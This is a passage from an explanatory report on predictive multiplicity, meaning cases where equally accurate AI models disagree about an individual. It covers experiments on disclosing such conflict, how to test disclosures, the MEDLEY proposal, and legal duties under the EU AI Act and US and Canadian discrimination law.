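There is much less evidence about people who see several answers from one chatbot. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, showed 19 people at a university one GPT-4 answer to a question and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. They found no statistically significant effects, including on trust, but a study this small could easily miss one. In interviews, some participants said they had checked the answers against each other and took agreement as a sign that the model was reliable.

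In one example from the paper, trusting the majority would have led to the wrong answer. The question was a logic puzzle about which of three girls has an elder brother, and eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. Someone who read the explanations might have noticed that they contradicted themselves.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) tests whether people notice contradictions within an explanation. According to Mishra and colleagues, it found that these contradictions reduced reliance specifically on wrong answers. A disclosure should have the same effect, but unlike a contradiction within one answer, a bare disagreement between answers gives people nothing to check.

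### Why the results differ

The tasks differed in how much help people had when the models conflicted. Reingold and colleagues had given their participants tips for spotting fake reviews. Mishra and colleagues showed people that the photographs and specifications pointed to different answers but didn't tell them how to interpret the difference. The explanations didn't help, because each covered only its own kind of data. None of these experiments compared disclosing a conflict alone with disclosing it and suggesting a next step, which is the comparison Ana's clinic most needs.

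In the car experiment, people who knew more about cars were more likely to reject wrong advice. A cardiologist who sees that four models recommend treatment can look for a reason in the patient's history. Ana can't check the models, but she knows best whether she minds taking a pill every day, so the disclosure should direct her to that question.

The dissent also varied in quality. In the film-review experiments, the people who disagreed most with the model were poor judges, while the trees in the Japanese experiment were equally accurate. A disclosure does harm if it reduces trust in a good model because a bad one disagrees.

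It is harder to explain why agreement made people follow the AI more in the car experiment but not in the first film-review experiment, where people did follow the AI less when the second opinion disagreed. Perhaps people who had seen a lot of disagreement became less willing to trust the AI, but nobody has tested this. The admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues can't explain the difference, because its officers saw only one model's score for each applicant.

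### Showing clinicians where models diverge

Doctors could also see the conflict before deciding what to tell a patient. Karolinska Institutet's *A new paradigm for medical AI* (2026) describes MEDLEY, a proposal by Farhad Abtahi and colleagues to run many different models on the same case and preserve their disagreements instead of averaging their answers. The doctor would also see what kind of data each model was trained on, since a model trained in one region may recognise a disease that is rare elsewhere.

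MEDLEY's standard view would show only the consensus and an uncertainty indicator, to avoid overwhelming doctors. They could open the minority diagnoses when needed, typically in complicated cases.

The researchers built a demonstration with more than 30 language models and tried it on invented cases. Consensus ranged from about 48% for complex conditions to over 90% for well-established diagnoses. In one case, a model trained on data from the Eastern Mediterranean flagged a genetic condition that all the others missed. Abtahi stresses that these aren't validated clinical findings, and says that researchers still need to compare doctors using MEDLEY with doctors using a single model or none.

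The demonstration shows that developers can build such a system, but not that it improves diagnosis. A model that disagrees with all the others will often be wrong. If each of 30 models independently raised a false alarm in 2% of cases, at least one would do so in about 45% of cases. The standard view may also have the same problem as the car experiment, since a doctor who sees a strong consensus may be less likely to notice a shared mistake. MEDLEY's models come from different developers, which should make their errors less alike, but earlier research found that models from different companies still often make the same mistakes.

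### How to test a disclosure

A deployer can test a disclosure by randomly assigning people to different wordings. For Ana's clinic, one group could see a single figure with advice, another only the range, and a third the full statement with a next step. A fourth group that sees only the average of the ten models would let the clinic tell whether people benefit from knowing about the conflict or just from better advice.

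The test should mainly measure the quality of people's decisions. Trust and satisfaction are easier to measure, but they can change without decisions improving, as in the hotel-review experiment. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such measures, lists separate ones for over-reliance, under-reliance and how often people switch to the AI's answer. To measure switching, the deployer has to record each person's own answer before showing the advice.

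The clinic can check whether people's choices fit what they want, even though it can't look up a correct answer to Ana's decision. Before showing people Ana's predictions, it could ask how high their risk would have to be for them to take the pills. After seeing the predictions, someone who said 7% should usually choose the pills, and someone who said 15% should usually decline.

The test also needs several kinds of case, including ones with known outcomes:

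| Case | What the disclosure should do |
|---|---|
| The models agree and are right | Leave people just as willing to follow the advice |
| The models agree and are wrong | Not make the mistake harder to notice |
| The models conflict | Help people choose by their own preferences or seek more evidence |

An average over all cases can hide serious harm. *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026) reports that after clinicians saw a model's output, their diagnostic accuracy rose from 55.2% to 70.0% when the model was right but fell from 38.6% to 29.9% when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose by about seven points, which on its own would have looked like a success.

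The deployer should also count missed illnesses and false alarms separately. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that withholding some of an AI model's predictions from clinicians reduced the harm from relying on the model too much, but increased missed diagnoses. Telling people "we aren't sure" could have a similar effect if they take it as permission to do nothing.

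To protect people like Boris, the clinic should decide in advance how large a drop it would accept in the share of people who follow sound advice, meaning advice that all the models support and that past outcomes bear out. It might set the limit at three percentage points. If the result is too imprecise to rule out a bigger drop, the clinic needs to test more people. Each participant should see several cases in a row, because a conflict about one case may make people doubt the advice in the next.

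The clinic also needs to check whether people understood the message. It could ask them whether "six of ten" means a 60% chance of staying healthy, whether the true risk could be above 14%, and what they would do next. By giving a short arithmetic test beforehand, the clinic could compare the disclosure's effect on people who find numbers hard with its effect on everyone else.

That comparison takes many more participants. If each person makes one decision, a clinic needs about 350 people per wording for a good chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 70% in good decisions. It needs about 1,400 per wording to detect a ten-point difference in the effect between the half who are better with numbers and the half who are worse. A small clinic would have to leave this to its supplier. Recruiting enough people for at least the simpler test is realistic. Büchter, Betsch and colleagues (2020), in *Communicating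 Uncertainty in Written Consumer Health Information to the Public*, recruited 2,099 members of the German public to compare eight descriptions of an invented tinnitus drug.

If the disclosure helps confident readers but leaves people with weak numeracy worse off, the clinic should adapt it for the second group rather than withhold it. The clinic could leave out the percentages, start by saying that the decision is close and what the next step is, and have a nurse talk the choice through with the patient. It should then test that version on people with weak numeracy.

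## Meeting legal duties

The law may already impose duties on a clinic or lender, or on the company that built its model. These include measuring and reporting how well the model performs, looking for a model that is fairer to protected groups, and telling people about the AI or explaining a decision to them. As of late 2026, neither EU law nor US federal law explicitly requires anyone to report that equally good models disagree about a person, but some scholars argue that existing duties already provide a basis for such a requirement.

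### When the EU's rules for high-risk systems start

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on the providers of "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring and software that sorts CVs among the high-risk uses, so the Act would cover Maya's loan if her lender operated in the EU. The model behind Ana's heart-risk estimate could also be high-risk, under a separate rule for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both provider and deployer.

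Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring, and in August 2027 for regulated products. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The Omnibus cites late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the change.

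Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only delayed its requirements. The second criticism holds for predictive multiplicity, where the Omnibus changed little except the dates. It did not change the wording of the main articles on accuracy and on information for deployers, so providers face the same question about individual performance, but 16 months later.

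The answer to that question will probably depend more on technical standards than on the Act itself. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, one the EU has officially recognised for that purpose. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce standards, but they missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

Only one of these standards has come out so far. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for a provider's quality management system, so it concerns how the provider organises its work. It took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standards bodies are still developing the rest, including those on accuracy. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asks the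 Commission to make that process more open. Openness matters because the people who write the accuracy standards may in practice decide whether providers have to look at individuals at all.

### The case for reporting conflict person by person

*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* sets out the most detailed argument that the Act already covers conflicting predictions. It goes roughly as follows:

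1. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy.
2. "Accuracy" here means more than the share of correct predictions. In its request for standards, the Commission defined it as the system's capability to perform the task it was designed for.
3. Under Article 11 and Annex IV, the provider's technical documentation must cover accuracy for "specific persons". Under Article 13, the instructions for deployers must cover performance for "specific persons" when appropriate.
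4. If equally accurate models are sharply split about someone, they can't predict reliably for that person. The conflict ratio is therefore a measure of individual performance.
5. A provider can't know in advance whom its customers will assess, so it should give them a tool that calculates the conflict ratio for each new person.

The company that sold Maya's lender its model could also supply the other nine models. The lender's staff would then see, next to the refusal, that four of the ten models would have approved her. Frohnapfel and colleagues recommend that deployers have a person review cases like this. They acknowledge that the Act does not currently require deployers to do so, and they present the tool as one possible way for providers to comply.

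### Whether "specific persons" means individuals

The European Commission's *Article 13* and *Annex IV* use the phrase "specific persons or groups of persons". Frohnapfel and colleagues leave out the last four words when they quote it. The omission doesn't defeat their argument, because the full phrase still mentions persons as well as groups. They could even have used the full phrase as support. If legislators had cared only about groups, they would have had no reason to add "specific persons", and lawyers usually avoid readings that make words redundant.

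But the rest of the text makes the individual reading less likely. The provider must write the documentation before it puts the system on the market, when nobody knows that Maya will apply for a loan. The persons in question are those on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and nobody designs a credit model for Maya in particular. Annex IV also requires "degrees of accuracy", which is odd for one person if the model makes a single yes-or-no prediction that is either right or wrong.

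The words "specific persons" also have a use unrelated to conflict ratios. A company that built speech-recognition software for one patient with a speech impairment, or a system that identifies particular employees by their faces, could test how often the system is right about each of those people. For a credit model, the phrase more plausibly requires results for kinds of people, such as applicants over 70 or those with short credit histories.

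The words "when appropriate" weaken the argument further. Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that performance information "can include" individuals, but in their summary they write that the articles "require" it. The articles support only the weaker claim. Annex IV has a similar qualification, since its list covers information "as applicable to the relevant AI system".

Even with these qualifications, a provider can't leave out whatever it likes, because Article 13 also requires enough transparency for deployers to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. If a provider's models agree about 99% of applicants, it could reasonably decide that reporting on individuals isn't appropriate. That decision would be much harder to defend if the provider knew that its models conflicted about one applicant in five. But wording that calls for a judgement about each system can't support a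 general duty to supply a conflict tool with all of them.

Another part of Article 13 seems a firmer basis. The instructions must describe any "known and foreseeable circumstances" that may affect the system's expected accuracy, and this requirement isn't limited to cases where it is appropriate. In the Adult income data, a majority vote was wrong much more often about the people on whom the models disagreed most. If a provider found the same pattern in its own tests, it would know of such a circumstance and have good reason to tell deployers how to recognise these cases. The simplest way might be the tool that Frohnapfel and colleagues propose.

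A provider could object that "circumstances" refers to conditions of use, such as blurred scans, not kinds of applicant. A provider that has never trained a second model could also say that it knows of no conflict, though the problem is so well documented now that it is hard to call unforeseeable. No court has ruled on any of this, because the duties aren't in force.

Even if the law did require a tool that shows when models conflict, the provider shouldn't label the tool's output "accuracy for this person", because models that agree can all be wrong.

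Maya wouldn't see any of this information either. The technical documentation is for the authorities and the outside bodies that assess some systems, and the instructions are for the lender.

### The argument for a duty to look for a fairer model

American civil rights law also bears on the choice between equally good models. It distinguishes disparate treatment, which is treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, from disparate impact, which is using a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification. In an employment case about disparate impact, the worker must first show that the practice disproportionately harms the group. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by identifying an alternative that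 would meet the employer's needs with less harm to the group.

Predictive multiplicity makes such an alternative likely, because if many models are equally accurate, some will probably have a smaller effect on disadvantaged groups. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out that discussions of fairness often assume a single best model, so that any fairer model must be less accurate.

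Suppose a lender could build ten equally accurate models. All ten approve 60% of white applicants, but their approval rates for Black applicants range from 42% to 51%. If the lender deploys one that approves 43%, it turns away 80 more Black applicants in every 1,000 than it would with the model that approves 51%, with no gain in accuracy. A developer who compared the models only on accuracy would probably not notice this difference.

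Black and colleagues conclude that companies should have a legal duty to search for less discriminatory models before deploying one with a disparate impact. They propose that courts could require a company defending its model to show that it made a reasonable search, and that regulators could make the search a required part of building a model. They put the burden on companies because developers already compare many candidate models, while a rejected applicant usually has neither the data nor the computing power to search for an alternative.

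They support this with *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court said employment discrimination law aims to remove "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers". A refusal that brings no gain in accuracy looks unnecessary. But as of 2024 no court had addressed whether there is a duty to search, so the duty was a proposal for what the law should recognise. The proposal covers only employment, housing and credit.

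EU law makes it easier to search for the fairest of several equally accurate models but doesn't require anyone to do so. Providers of high-risk systems will have to detect and correct harmful bias, which often means comparing results by ethnicity or another sensitive trait. The Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows them to process such data for this purpose, under strict safeguards, if no other data would do. The article extends this permission to deployers and to providers of other systems, explicitly without obliging them to look for bias.

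### How far a search has to go

It's easy to find a better model in hindsight. Once the lender knows which applicants repaid, someone can build a model that fits those records almost perfectly and treats every group well, but it may fail on next year's applicants. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, argue that any definition of such an algorithm has to deal with this problem, and that it must rely on what would have been reasonable as well as on numbers. They find mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a company can search for one, but consider those limits weak.

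Luck also makes the fairest-looking model appear fairer than it is. Suppose all ten models would approve the same share of Black applicants in the long run, but chance moves each measured rate independently, with a standard deviation of two percentage points. The highest measured rate would then be about three points too high on average. The lender should therefore choose the model using one set of applicants and measure the gap again on another, as it should when choosing the most accurate model.

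The lender also needs a reason to stop training new models. If the models differ only by random seed, each is in effect a random draw, so the chance that the next one will have a smaller gap than all n models so far is 1/(n + 1). That is about 9% after ten models and 1% after 100. A lender can use this calculation to defend stopping at 100. But the formula doesn't show how large the next improvement would be, and it doesn't cover other features or other kinds of model, which might reduce the gap much more than another seed would.

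The search might not help Maya, because the model with the smallest gap between groups could still refuse her. But it would give the lender a reason for its choice of model.

### What lenders do, and the present federal position

American lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors. Every interviewee who worked at an institution covered by fair lending law described a dedicated team, and the institutions had formal procedures for testing models. Staff typically began by rating a model's risk, with closer checks for models that directly affect consumers. They then looked for features that could stand in for race or another protected trait.

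Firms varied widely in how they tested for discrimination and searched for fairer models. The researchers approached more than 100 people, partly through their own contacts, and recruited those with experience of this work, so lenders that take it seriously may be overrepresented. The interviews also can't show how much fairer the resulting models were.

The interviews suggest that lenders do compliance work mainly because of examinations by financial regulators, who can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint. By contrast, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law relies almost entirely on complaints. Someone like Maya can hardly complain that a company didn't use a fairer model if she doesn't know the model exists, so inspections seem much better suited to this problem. However, fair lending law applies to the lender and not to a company that only sells credit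 scores, whereas the EU's Act puts most of the duties on the provider.

Federal enforcement has since weakened. A 2025 executive order made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for agencies. After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from Regulation B, its rule for applying the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The rule change doesn't settle whether the Act itself prohibits disparate impact, and the researchers note that courts have consistently found that it does. Rejected applicants can still sue, and the laws on employment and housing discrimination still allow disparate-impact claims. But a lender now has less reason to expect an examiner to ask whether it looked for a fairer model, and that expectation had driven much of the work.

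### What organisations have to tell people

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. So Omar must be able to tell that a machine is advising him about his fever, but the company doesn't have to tell him that the chatbot would have given different advice in six of 20 runs. Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it, but the mark doesn't show whether the advice is reliable.

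For high-risk systems such as credit scoring, deployers will have to tell people that the system was used in a decision about them. Someone harmed by the decision will also be able to ask about the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Suppose Maya's lender had refused her after seeing that four of ten models would approve her. She could argue that the conflict was a main element of its decision. If the lender had never compared the models, it would have no conflict to explain, so this right works best alongside a legal duty to check for conflicts.

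EU data protection law already gives people some rights to an explanation. In a 2025 case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice held that a person affected by an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. It suggested that one way to do this might be to say how far different personal data would have changed the result. Maya could learn from such an explanation that a higher income would have got her the loan, but not that a different seed would have done so too.

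In Italy, Law 132/2025 gives patients the right to know that AI is being used in their care and leaves the decision about treatment to the doctor. If Ana lived there, her doctor would have to mention the AI even if Hatherley's ethical objections to such a duty were correct. But any duty to tell her that the decision is close would have to come from the general law of informed consent.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. This right is in the statute, so a regulator can't abolish it by changing its own rules. A lender could truthfully tell Maya that her income was too low for the loan, because that was why its model refused her. The notice has to explain the lender's decision, but it doesn't have to say how easily that decision could have gone the other way.

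### The gap for people outside discrimination law

Under Canadian employment law, an arbitrary choice of model can harm someone and leave them with no legal claim. Suppose Priya applies for a job with a private company in Toronto. The company's model rejects her, but four of ten equally accurate models that differ only in their random seed would have shortlisted her.

Under the test in *Moore v. British Columbia (Education)* (2012), a person who complains of discrimination has to show that they have a protected characteristic, that they suffered an adverse effect, and that the characteristic was a factor in that effect. Priya can show that she lost a chance at the job. But if the seed made the difference, and it had nothing to do with her sex, ethnicity or age, she can't show that a protected characteristic was a factor. The employer could even use the arbitrariness in its defence, as evidence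 that her ethnicity didn't decide her case.

She would have a better argument if the models conflicted much more about people of her ethnic background, because her ethnicity would then have made her more likely to get an unreliable decision. This could happen even if the models' error rates were the same for every group. To prove it, she would need the conflict ratio for each group, which only the employer or its supplier could calculate.

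Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen applicants. Priya might therefore know that a model assessed her, but she would still have no general right to make a private employer justify its choice of model.

People have more protection against decisions by public bodies. Canadian courts can set aside a government decision as unreasonable if it isn't justified. A man refused a carer by a benefits agency could argue that a random seed isn't a justification, although a court might accept the agency's reasons for using the model in general. Legislators could extend protection to private decisions by giving people a right to a review when equally good models are sharply divided about them, without treating arbitrariness as a form of discrimination.

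### A record the provider can keep

Whichever of these duties apply, a provider will find it easier to meet them if it has written down how it chose its model. For the credit model in Maya's case, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Set examined | Ten models of the same kind, trained on resampled data with different seeds, and tested on 20,000 applicants whose records played no part in training |
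| Tolerance | One percentage point of accuracy, because the lender would accept a loss of that size for a fairer model. All ten models scored between 88.4% and 89.2% |
| Conflict found | At least one model dissented about 18% of applicants, and at least three dissented about 6%. The record gives the same figures for each protected group |
| Rule chosen | Deploy the model with the smallest approval gap between groups. Send a refusal to a loan officer if at least three of the ten models would approve |
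| Reason | On past cases, a majority vote was wrong about 36% of applicants when at least three models dissented and 8% of the others. A loan officer can ask for newer pay slips, and will need to review about 4% of all applications |

Under this rule, Maya's application would go to a loan officer. The record should also include the models that did not meet the tolerance, the searches that found nothing better, and the date the provider set the rule. The provider should set the rule before it sees who would benefit.

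Much of this fits into documentation that the AI Act will require anyway. Annex IV covers the main design choices and the reasons for them, trade-offs, test methods, the choice of performance measures, and signed and dated test reports. The Omnibus lets smaller companies submit this information on a simplified form.

The guide to technical documentation from Spain's AI authority (AESIA, 2025) repeats the rule that providers must keep the documentation available to the authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The provider should keep the rejected models, or the data, code and seeds needed to rebuild them, for the same period.

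Such a record could help people sue a provider, since it shows that the company knew about the conflict. A company can avoid this risk by never checking. Courts and regulators could reduce the incentive not to check by giving a company credit for a documented, reasonable search and holding the absence of one against it. The proposed duty to search would have much the same effect in discrimination cases, because a company without a record would struggle to show that it had searched.
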